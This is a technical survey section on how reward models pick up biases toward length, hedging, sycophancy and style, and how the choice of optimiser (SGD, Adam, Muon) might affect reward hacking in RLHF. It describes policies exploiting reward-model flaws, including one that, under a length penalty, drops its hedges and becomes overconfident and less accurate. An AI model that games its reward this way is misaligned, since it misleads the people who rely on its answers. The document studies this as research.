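Worst-group accuracy can directly test whether the optimiser changes how much a reward model relies on length. An experimenter could train copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons with SGD, Adam and Muon until all three reach the same loss, then split the held-out pairs by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter. If the three models were equally accurate when the longer response was preferred but differed when the shorter one was, the optimiser would have changed that reliance.

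## Why trained reward models favour length, style and wording

Researchers have measured biases in trained reward models and can partly explain their causes. Length, hedging and agreement with the user all affect scores that should depend on whether an answer is right. The training data, the pretrained network, the way the network computes its score and the random seed can each change these biases, so an effect of the optimiser would have to be large enough to distinguish from the effects of these four factors.

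### Five biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models. Four are recent and rank at or near the top of RewardBench2, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. The fifth, from 2023, is based on DeBERTa, an older language model.

The test for length bias used grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers stay correct however long the explanation is. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that responded only to correctness would score the padded and unpadded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

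The hedging test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much less often that answer scored higher than a wrong one. The sycophancy test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions the reward model had answered correctly, and counted how often the model switched to the suggestion. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

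| Reward model | Picks the correct answer, concise | Picks the correct answer, padded | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |

DeBERTa has the usual bias towards long answers. It can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, so its score of 83.7% on padded answers reflects their length alone. The four newer models favour short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. "Length bias" in a recent reward model may therefore mean that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct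 one, and a policy could exploit that by giving short answers.

The hedging results are more uniform. When both answers to a school mathematics question were wrong, each of the four newer models gave the higher score to the hedged one less than 6% of the time, even though admitting doubt is better in that case. But this bias against hedging depends on the questions. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, the AllenAI model gave the higher score to the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

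The other two biases were new findings for reward models. One concerns the order of a question's answer options. On multiple-choice mathematics, accuracy varied with the position of the correct option, with a standard deviation across the four positions of 28 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 points for the other models. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the standard deviation was at most about 5 points for the newer models.

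The other is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probability each assigned to a response than the others did, then correlated this with the reward over 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring these larger correlations suggests that one model's style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses rank. A policy that already writes in the favoured style would start with an advantage unrelated to quality.

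### Which biases sit in the reward head

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. They averaged the final hidden states of padded correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a unit vector $p$. They then deleted that direction from every hidden state $h$ before the reward head scored it. If $w$ is the head's weight vector, the new score is

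$$w\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h.$$

Deleting a direction from the hidden states is the same as giving the head no weight along it, as the right-hand side shows. If this removes a bias, much of that bias came from how the head distributed its weight, which is what the margin theorems for linear models describe.

The correction for length mostly worked. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%, while their accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%, and DeBERTa's fell back to chance. A similar correction for hedging reduced the average penalty in every newer model to less than two points. Correcting for sycophancy did not work, because any correction that reduced a reward model's preference for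 answers agreeing with wrong users also reduced its preference for answers agreeing with right ones, or had some other drawback.

So an optimiser could plausibly change a bias towards length or confident wording only by dividing the head's weight differently among existing features. It would probably have to change the features themselves to reduce sycophancy. Reducing a bias might also bring only a small benefit. When Fein and colleagues used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

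### What the data and the base model explain

A preference label carries very little information about the reason for the preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows this with generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. It compares their critiques with ones that people wrote for the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but wrote a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging did so in 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself judged whether the critiques matched, using a method that agreed with hand labels in about nine of ten cases on a small test set. In ordinary mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. Bad reasons often lead to the right choice in a comparison because there are only two options, whereas a mathematics problem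 has many possible answers. Neither training that rewards only the choice nor the Bradley-Terry loss for a scalar reward model can distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

Three of the five models Fein and colleagues studied are Skywork models, which allow a rough comparison because they share a training pipeline but start from different pretrained networks. Padding lowers their accuracy by 7.5 to 13.9 points, and between 24% and 43% of the time they favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. The base model therefore changes the size of both biases but not their direction.

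The two Llama-based models share a base family and size but were trained with different pipelines. The AllenAI model loses 25 points to padding and the Skywork model loses 7.5, and the AllenAI model sides with a wrong user nearly twice as often. Something in the pipeline matters at least as much as the base model. The data are the obvious candidate, but the pipeline also includes the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and optimiser. There is only one finished model from each combination, so we can't separate the effects of these factors or rule out chance.

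### Explicit and implicit reward models

The way a network turns its internal state into a score also affects what it learns to reward. An explicit reward model has the usual linear head on the final hidden state. An implicit reward model has no head, and its reward comes from the probabilities the language model assigns to the response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

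where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. A response gets a high reward if training has made it more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The result is both the policy and its own reward model.

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same network and use the same data and loss. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked why implicit reward models usually rank new responses less accurately. They first worked out how a gradient step on one comparison changes the reward of another response, assuming the hidden states stay fixed.

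For an explicit model, let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses and $\bar h$ that of the other response. Its reward changes by

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\;\bar h\cdot(h^+-h^-).$$

The reward depends on the text only through the model's hidden states. Pretrained networks tend to give similar hidden states to sentences with similar meanings, so raising the reward of the preferred response also raises the reward of a paraphrase, even if the two share no words.

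For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the other response and one from a training response. Take a token $a$ in the other response and a token $b$ in the preferred one, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the model's next-token probabilities at their positions. To first order, the pair contributes the dot product of the hidden states at those positions, multiplied by a common positive factor and by

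$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v).$$

Tokens from the rejected response contribute with the opposite sign.

Suppose the model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of one half each at both positions. If $a$ and $b$ are both "yes", $\rho$ is $1-0.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$, and the reward goes up. If the preferred response used "yes" and the other uses "certainly", $\rho$ is $-0.5$, and the reward goes down. Although the two words mean the same thing, they share the probability at each position, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. Similarly, a step that makes "no" less likely can raise the reward of "nope".

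Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for single-token responses. The last layer of a language model has one row of weights $U_v$ for each token $v$, and the gap between the rewards of tokens $a$ and $b$ is $\beta(U_a-U_b)\cdot h$ minus its starting value. A comparison between two tokens therefore produces a gradient only in their two rows. Tokens absent from the training responses keep their original weights, so the reward gap between any two of them stays at zero and the model ranks them no better than chance. The explicit model can rank the same tokens correctly if the hidden states are well arranged.

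The theorem assumes gradient descent, but changing the optimiser would not fix the implicit model, because the failure comes from the form of the reward. If a row has zero gradient at every step, Adam's running averages for it are zero, so the row never changes. Muon doesn't change it either, because a row of zeros in the gradient matrix stays zero after orthogonalisation. Weight decay would shrink the unused rows, but it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

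The guarantee for the explicit model does depend on the optimiser, because it uses Soudry and colleagues' result that gradient descent approaches the largest $\ell_2$ margin. Sign descent would instead change the other response's reward by $\eta\,\bar h\cdot\mathrm{sign}(h^+-h^-)$, so it could rank some unfamiliar responses differently.

### Accuracy on paraphrases and new subjects

Razin and colleagues used Adam in all their experiments and trained all the parameters, so the hidden states could change. In a controlled test, they trained four small language models as both explicit and implicit reward models, with three seeds each. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Preferred responses ended in "yes" or "sure" and rejected ones in "no" or "never". The reward models were then tested on rewordings such as "certainly" and "nope". Both kinds ranked the original responses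 perfectly. On the rewordings, the explicit models were again perfect, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Accuracy that far below one half means that training had moved the rewards for the reworded responses in the wrong direction, which is consistent with the formula for $\rho$.

A more realistic test used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. Both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99% of the training comparisons correctly and had similar training losses. The table gives their average accuracy on new comparisons, in per cent.

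| Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models score about 11 points higher on general conversation with the original wording, and paraphrasing lowers the scores of both kinds of model by almost the same amount, 6.5 and 6.7 points. Razin and colleagues reply that new test responses always differ in wording from the training responses, so the first row also partly measures sensitivity to wording. This is reasonable, but it makes the paraphrase result weaker evidence than the 2% figure from the controlled test.

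The second set of models gives a clearer contrast. After training on RewardMATH, the two kinds were almost equally accurate on held-out problems from the same source (97.1% and 97.2%). On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, barely better than guessing. But the implicit models scored higher on code after either kind of training, so neither kind of model is better on all unfamiliar data.

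Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models, but could not write a single correct route.

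These results show that reward models trained with the same optimiser can do equally well on the training comparisons and still differ greatly elsewhere. Explicit and implicit reward models have different parameters and therefore different gradients. The optimiser determines how each gradient changes the parameters, so it could plausibly cause differences too. However, we can't infer the size of the optimiser's effect from the gap between explicit and implicit models.

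### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even if an optimiser made reward models rely less on length, a policy trained on the result might still hack its reward in a new way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where correcting one bias causes the policy to exploit another.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in the first table, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran four seeds at each penalty. At the highest penalty, the average response fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell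 from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of correctness. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the tendency to give in to a user's objections did not change noticeably. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy were the same as before the GRPO training, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause.

The hedging results suggest how this happened. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy drops by 27 points when the correct answer contains a hedge, so a policy that drops its hedges uses fewer tokens and also scores higher with the reward model. The policy's loss of accuracy is harder to explain. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and a policy that avoids 2.7 points of penalty by cutting 34 tokens may lose accuracy because it leaves out useful content. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the loss to pressure moving from length to confidence, but the reported results do not rule out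 this more direct explanation.

A small example, invented for illustration, shows that substitution can happen even when the correction leaves the reward for confidence unchanged. Let the reward be a weighted sum of length and confidence with weights $w$, and let the two features vary among the starting policy's responses according to a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The policy that maximises the usual objective with KL coefficient $\lambda$ then moves the average features by

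$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Sigma w.$$

Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1, their covariance is −0.5 because hedging adds words and lowers confidence, and $\lambda=1$. With weights $(1,1)$, both rise by 0.5. With the weight on length set to zero, length falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1, so the correction doubles the drift in confidence. If the covariance were +0.5, both would rise by 1.5 before the correction. Afterwards, length would rise by 0.5 and confidence by 1, so the correction would reduce both increases.

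The covariance is a property of the starting policy, and no test of the reward model on a fixed set of responses can reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which every score on the fixed test set is identical, even scores that use the true reward. The same correction works with the first policy, works but increases another bias with the second, shifts the problem to another feature and lowers quality with the third, and only lowers quality with the fourth. Telling these outcomes apart requires training the policy or sampling from it, then measuring several features of its responses.

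Published work rarely does this. Of 30 papers on correcting preference-learning biases that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed, none reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without strengthening another. They also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all responses together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter responses, three of them with a stronger length correlation than before. (The competing method in that test was Fein and colleagues' own, and the two papers share authors.)

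Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length. They used a larger reward model to stand in for the true objective. Its rating of the policy still fell when the policy trained on prompts from a different source than the ODIN reward model's data.

Changing the optimiser changes the weights on many features at once, whereas a length penalty changes the weight on only one. In the earlier linear example, moving from gradient descent to Adam changed the weights from $(4,1,1)$ to $(1,1,1)$, which made the second and third features more important relative to the first. A comparison of optimisers that measured only length could therefore show an improvement while confident errors or flattery increased.

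### How much the seed changes

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models can differ even when only the random seed changes. A difference between optimisers has to exceed the variation between seeds before it can be attributed to the optimiser.

Razin and colleagues' explicit models trained on UltraFeedback had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.9 points on familiar comparisons, but 4.1 points on RewardBench mathematics. If an experimenter trained three reward models with each of two optimisers, and the models varied this much, the difference between the optimisers would have to be about 2 points on the familiar comparisons, or about 9 points on the mathematics, to be detectable by the usual 5% standard. (The published figures are averages over six language models, so a single language model probably varies more.) An optimiser's bias should appear on unfamiliar responses,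 where chance differences are also largest.

Starting each pair of runs from the same pretrained model and initial head, with the comparisons in the same order, would remove some of this noise. The experimenter could then check whether reward models trained with different optimisers disagree about the policy's responses more often than those trained with the same optimiser and different seeds. Measuring only accuracy could miss such a difference.

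An ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models, reduces the variation from seeds. Suppose each member's weight on length is $b+e_i$, where $b$ is common to all members and $e_i$ varies independently with the seed. Averaging $k$ members divides the standard deviation of the seed-dependent part by $\sqrt k$ but does not change $b$. If the optimiser shifts every member's weight in the same direction, that shift is part of $b$, and adding members trained with the same optimiser will not remove it. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that all members of an ensemble can overrate the same poor response.

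Members trained with different optimisers might have different values of $b$, so mixing them could cancel some of the shared error. No published study appears to have tried this. Mixing different kinds of reward model has had uneven results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues averaged an ordinary reward model with one trained to score separate qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The average helped when used to train the policy with PPO, but when used only to pick the best of many samples, it did worse than the ordinary model alone because the second model was weak.

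### Which optimisers reward-model studies have used

Reward models are usually trained with Adam or AdamW, and papers on reward-model bias seldom study the optimiser's effect. Razin and colleagues trained every model with Adam. On UltraFeedback they used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, batches of 32 comparisons and five passes through the data. They found the same pattern at half and at five times that learning rate. Fein and colleagues compare finished models by base network and pipeline, but don't isolate the optimiser's effect. The one-pass reward-modelling study mentioned earlier used both SGD and Adam, but it measured overall performance, not which features the models rewarded.

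Razin and colleagues' settings are a real example of the short runs considered earlier. They trained on 2,000 comparisons in batches of 32 for five passes, which takes about 310 steps. Even if every step were full size and in the same direction, a parameter would move by only 0.0003. Yet the average training loss fell below 0.04, which corresponds to a score gap of about 3.2.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment with DPO. *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) introduces Soren, a variant of Muon, and trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with four optimisers. The average score over six benchmarks was 57.6 with AdamW, 59.4 with HTMuon (another variant), 59.6 with Muon and 61.1 with Soren. DPO fits an implicit reward model, so this experiment varied a reward model's optimiser while holding the preference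 data fixed. But the benchmarks test the resulting policy in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They do not measure how accurately its implicit reward ranks new responses, or whether that reward favours length. AdamW may have scored lower because it preserved less of the model's existing knowledge.

Studies of optimisers in reinforcement learning can't fill the gap either. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* describes the evidence on using Muon after pretraining as mixed, and its own comparisons concern the policy rather than the reward model.

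DPO is also a poor test of reward hacking, because one optimiser shapes the reward and the policy together, as with DeepSeek-V4's shared judge and policy. Still, anyone with the weights of the four models from the DPO comparison could answer part of the question without further training, by comparing how the models' implicit rewards rank long and short, hedged and confident, or original and paraphrased answers. Calculating these rewards requires only the probabilities that the trained and starting models assign to each response.

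## How the policy's optimiser changes what reinforcement learning updates

Even when the reward model is frozen, the policy's optimiser can affect which of the reward model's errors the policy exploits, and how soon. In theory, Adam and SGD can respond to the same scores in opposite ways. Experiments with real policies, none of which measured reward hacking, have found smaller differences, and much of the difference they did find seems to come from step size.

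### Multiplying the rewards by a constant

Policy-gradient methods estimate

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

from sampled responses, where $b$ is the baseline score. If every reward and the baseline become $c$ times as large, so does $g$, and SGD takes steps $c$ times as long. Adam's average gradient $m$ and its divisor $\sqrt v$ both grow by a factor of $c$, so their ratio stays the same and the policy takes the same steps as before. Muon's steps don't change either, because Muon discards the strengths of the gradient's directions.

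A KL penalty complicates this. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the reward and $g_{KL}$ that of the divergence, the policy follows

$$c\,g_r - \lambda\,g_{KL} = c\,\Big(g_r - \frac{\lambda}{c}\,g_{KL}\Big).$$

Rewards grow when a reward model trains for longer. If they grow by a factor of $c$, the KL penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward under any optimiser, and under SGD the effective learning rate also grows by a factor of $c$. GRPO avoids both effects by rescaling the rewards within each group of responses.

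Adam's steps do change if the scale of the rewards changes during a run. Suppose the policy finds an exploit that suddenly makes every gradient ten times as large. SGD's steps become ten times as long at once and stay that way. With the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999, Adam's $m$ adjusts within a few dozen steps, but $\sqrt v$ takes thousands. Adam's steps therefore rise to about 5.2 times their former size after 17 steps, then shrink slowly, and are still twice their former size after 270. So Adam softens the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. (Many training programs also cap the overall size of the gradient, which can limit it under either optimiser.)

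Adam's updates are invariant to gradient scale only while its divisors are much larger than the stability constant $\varepsilon$, and the divisors are closer to $\varepsilon$ in reinforcement learning than in reward-model training. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded Adam's divisors during reinforcement learning on code. Most were between about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, only 10 to 100 times the default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. Dividing all the rewards by 100 would reduce most of these divisors to $\varepsilon$ or below, and Adam would start to behave like SGD.

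The effect of $\varepsilon$ also depends on where the program adds it. PyTorch adds it after correcting $v$ for its start at zero. TensorFlow's traditional version adds it before the correction, which makes $\varepsilon$ effectively about 32 times larger on the first step and 1.3 times larger after a thousand steps. With a gradient of $10^{-7}$ and $\varepsilon$ set to $10^{-8}$ in both, the first step is $0.91\eta$ in PyTorch and $0.24\eta$ in TensorFlow. Hugging Face's 2023 account of PPO implementation details linked this difference to a larger KL divergence early in RLHF with PyTorch's version.

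### Steady gradients and noisy ones

Adam also takes larger steps on parameters with small but consistent gradients than on those with large but noisy ones. Its average step for a gradient with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ is $\eta\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+s^2}$, by the formula for noisy gradients given earlier. Suppose one parameter makes the policy's answers longer and another makes them more often correct. Extra length raises the reward slightly on almost every prompt, while correctness raises it more on average but by an amount that varies widely between batches. The table gives average steps as multiples of the learning rate.

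| Feature | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (spurious) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Correctness (core) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

SGD moves the correctness parameter ten times as far as the length parameter, whereas Adam moves the length parameter seven times as far as the correctness parameter. A policy trained with Adam would therefore learn to pad its answers long before it learned to answer correctly.

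The opposite can also happen. If an exploit earns a high reward but works on only a few prompts, its gradient is large and noisy. If correctness brings a small, steady gain, Adam favours correctness and SGD favours the exploit. Batch size also affects the comparison. In the length example, batches a hundred times larger reduce the standard deviations to 0.001 for length and 0.1 for correctness. Adam's average steps become 0.995 and 0.71, so the step for length is still larger, but only by a factor of 1.4.

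The illustration also assumes that separate parameters carry the two features. Suppose instead that one parameter carries their scaled sum and another their scaled difference, as in the earlier example of features turned by 45 degrees. If the two sources of noise are independent, the noise from correctness dominates both parameters, so Adam divides both gradients by almost the same number. Converted back to the original features, its average steps are 0.14 for correctness and 0.014 for length. This is the same ten-to-one ratio as SGD's, so Adam no longer favours length. The table therefore shows that the effect is possible, not that it is likely, because nobody knows how far length and correctness share parameters in a large network.

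For Muon, the relevant question is whether the features occupy separate directions of a weight matrix. An appendix to *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* analyses a simplified Muon whose directions are fixed in advance. If a direction's gradient has mean $s$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, Muon's average step along it is proportional to

$$2\Phi(s/\sigma)-1,$$

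where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Put the length and correctness features into separate directions, with the means and deviations in the table, and the average steps are 0.68 and 0.08. Muon would then favour steady gradients about as strongly as Adam does in the original illustration. In practice noise also affects which directions the decomposition finds, and this formula leaves that out.

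### When the reward hardly varies

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training raises both the proxy reward and the true reward slowly when the variance of the reward is low, meaning that the reward model gives similar scores to most of what the starting policy writes. A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still give them nearly equal scores, so a more accurate reward model can improve a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. The variance also depends on the policy, so different starting policies may need different reward models.

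A policy with only two possible responses shows why. Let it choose the better one with probability $p$, and let the reward model score that response higher by $d$. The variance of the reward is $p(1-p)d^2$, and the gradient with respect to the log-odds of choosing the better response is

$$p(1-p)\,d.$$

The variance can be low because the gap $d$ is small or because the policy almost never writes one of the two responses. The gradient is small in both cases, so SGD is slow, but whether Adam is also slow depends on which of the two causes the low variance.

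If the gap $d$ is small, Adam largely removes the problem. Shrinking $d$ from 1 to 0.01 makes the gradient and its sampling noise a hundred times smaller, just as rescaling the reward would. SGD then learns a hundred times more slowly, while Adam takes the same steps as before until the gradients approach $\varepsilon$.

The case of a rare response is more complicated. With exact gradients, $d=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, SGD needs about 1,080 steps to raise $p$ from 1% to 50%, and about 10,100 steps if it starts from 0.1%. Sign descent needs 46 and 69. But the policy learns from samples. In a batch of $B$ samples, a rare response appears about $pB$ times, and Adam's average step is roughly

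$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{pB}{1+pB}}.$$

At $p=0.001$, this is $0.71\eta$ with 1,000 samples and $0.25\eta$ with 64. If a response occurs at least once in most batches, Adam therefore learns from it faster than the theorem suggests, but no optimiser can learn from responses that the policy never samples.

Adam's speed could be harmful when a reward model barely distinguishes two responses, because the small gap that remains may be an error. SGD changes the policy very slowly in response to such a gap, whereas Adam changes it as fast as it would for a large one. The KL penalty in the usual objective restores some protection. At the optimum, a gap of $d$ multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{d/\lambda}$ under any optimiser, so with a penalty coefficient of $\lambda=0.1$, a gap of 0.01 changes the odds by only about 10%. Methods that rescale rewards within a group, such as GRPO, remove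 this protection too, because they enlarge the small gap before weighing it against the penalty. Switching from Adam to SGD would therefore not stop small differences in score from affecting a policy trained with GRPO.

### SGD against AdamW

If per-coordinate normalisation strongly affected what a policy learned, removing it should change the results. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, mostly with GRPO. They tested AdamW, SGD, SGD with momentum, which removes only the normalisation, and RMSProp, which removes only the momentum. The table shows the average score, as a percentage, across six mathematics and science benchmarks, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens.

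| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

These differences are small, and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either moves the average by more than half a point. On code, SGD beat AdamW by over 8 points on first attempts. On a set of synthetic tasks that grow harder during training, SGD scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower. The researchers tried five learning rates for SGD but reported no search for AdamW, which they ran at $10^{-6}$. That rate was probably close to the best one, because *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* searched over AdamW's learning rate with nearly the same data, batch size and algorithm, and chose $1.41\times10^{-6}$ for both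 Qwen3 models it tested.

To explain the result, Mukherjee and colleagues compared Adam's divisors, $\sqrt v$, in reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. At step 50, the standard deviation of $\sqrt v$ across parameters was 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning. If every parameter had the same divisor, Adam's normalisation would only change the learning rate.

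However, 22 is a ratio of absolute spreads, and how unequally Adam treats parameters depends on the spread relative to the typical divisor. If every gradient in a network were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation of the divisors would also be 22 times smaller, but Adam would treat the parameters exactly as unequally as before. The paper's appendix is more informative because it gives each parameter's effective learning rate, which is Adam's nominal rate divided by that parameter's divisor. These rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most between 1 and 10. Adam therefore still treated the parameters unequally, with effective rates differing by up to a factor of ten across most of the network.

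This weakens the illustration with length and correctness, in which the two divisors differ by a factor of 71. SGD favours the correctness parameter by ten to one, so Adam would favour length only if the divisors differed by more than a factor of ten. At least one of the two parameters would then have to lie outside the bulk. That is possible, since nobody has located the parameters that carry length, but it would be unusual in the measured run.

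Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, but −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to the policy's changing data, which make old gradients misleading. Sampling noise would also produce a similarity near zero, and at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ the policy may change little over the ten or so steps that dominate the average. If noise is the cause, each parameter's divisor mostly reflects the noise in its gradient, and Adam's average step is close to $\eta\mu/s$. The illustration depends on these conditions, so only the limited spread of the divisors counts against it, not the near-zero similarity.

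### Why sparse updates are not evidence of less hacking

AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, and SGD changed about 0.01%. For two reasons, this difference is only weak evidence that SGD alters the policy less and so leaves less room for reward hacking.

The number of parameters counted as changed depends on step size. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a parameter as changed if it had moved by more than $10^{-5}$. SGD's learning rate was 0.1, while AdamW's effective rates were mostly between 1 and 10, so SGD moved a typical parameter 10 to 100 times less. With SGD, a parameter with gradients of $10^{-7}$ would move by $10^{-8}$ per step. Even if all 270 steps of a run had the same sign, it would move by only $2.7\times10^{-6}$ and count as unchanged. AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can move the same parameter past the threshold in little more than ten full-sized steps.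 Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that AdamW enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise erase.

The other is that changing a few parameters can have a large effect on behaviour. In many language models, one row of the output layer, containing a few thousand weights, helps determine the probability of ending the response at each position. Changing only that row could lengthen or shorten every answer while altering less than 0.0001% of an 8-billion-parameter model. A policy could therefore learn a bias towards length through a sparser update than any Mukherjee and colleagues reported.

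Their experiments could not have settled the matter in any case, because they used no learned reward model and published neither KL divergences nor a comparison of the reward with an independent measure of quality. In the runs with PPO, the same optimiser also trained the critic, a second network that predicts rewards and supplies the baseline. AdamW changed 61% of the critic's parameters and SGD 8%. Changing the optimiser in PPO therefore affects the training of both networks, and a difference in the policy could come from either.

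### Muon and the size of the step

Studies of Muon show how easily step size can pass for a property of the optimiser. For *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which the agent earns a reward only if it completes the task. They compared AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with Muon at $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, under GRPO and two related algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. (Embeddings and some other parameters stayed with AdamW in the Muon runs.)

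With the smallest model, at half a billion parameters, Muon at the higher learning rate raised the success rate late in training by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the algorithm. These gains are averages over five seeds, and the 95% interval for GRPO's gain included zero. With 3 billion parameters, Muon's advantage was mostly due to learning-rate tuning. Under one of the related algorithms, the success rate averaged over training was 79.2% for AdamW at its default learning rate, 85.3% for AdamW at triple that rate, and 85.6% for Muon. All three runs finished with success rates of about 94%.

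Tuning the learning rate did not improve AdamW's results at the smallest size. Tripling the rate lowered the average result under both algorithms the researchers checked, and at $10^{-5}$ the agent stopped succeeding at all. They did not try rates below $10^{-6}$. Results also varied widely between runs, with success late in training at the tripled rate ranging from 3% to 63% under one algorithm.

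The researchers then measured how far each optimiser moved the weights. The table covers one matched comparison at the smallest size. Its middle column gives the root-mean-square update to the hidden matrices relative to AdamW's.

| Optimiser | Size of update | Late success |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 0.384 |
| Muon, higher rate | 3.53 | 0.656 |
| Muon, scaled to match AdamW | 0.80 | 0.255 |

Muon's advantage disappeared when its updates were about as large as AdamW's. The size-matched version also divides the updates differently among the layers, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of size. But larger steps clearly contributed to Muon's success, and AdamW could not reliably take steps that large.

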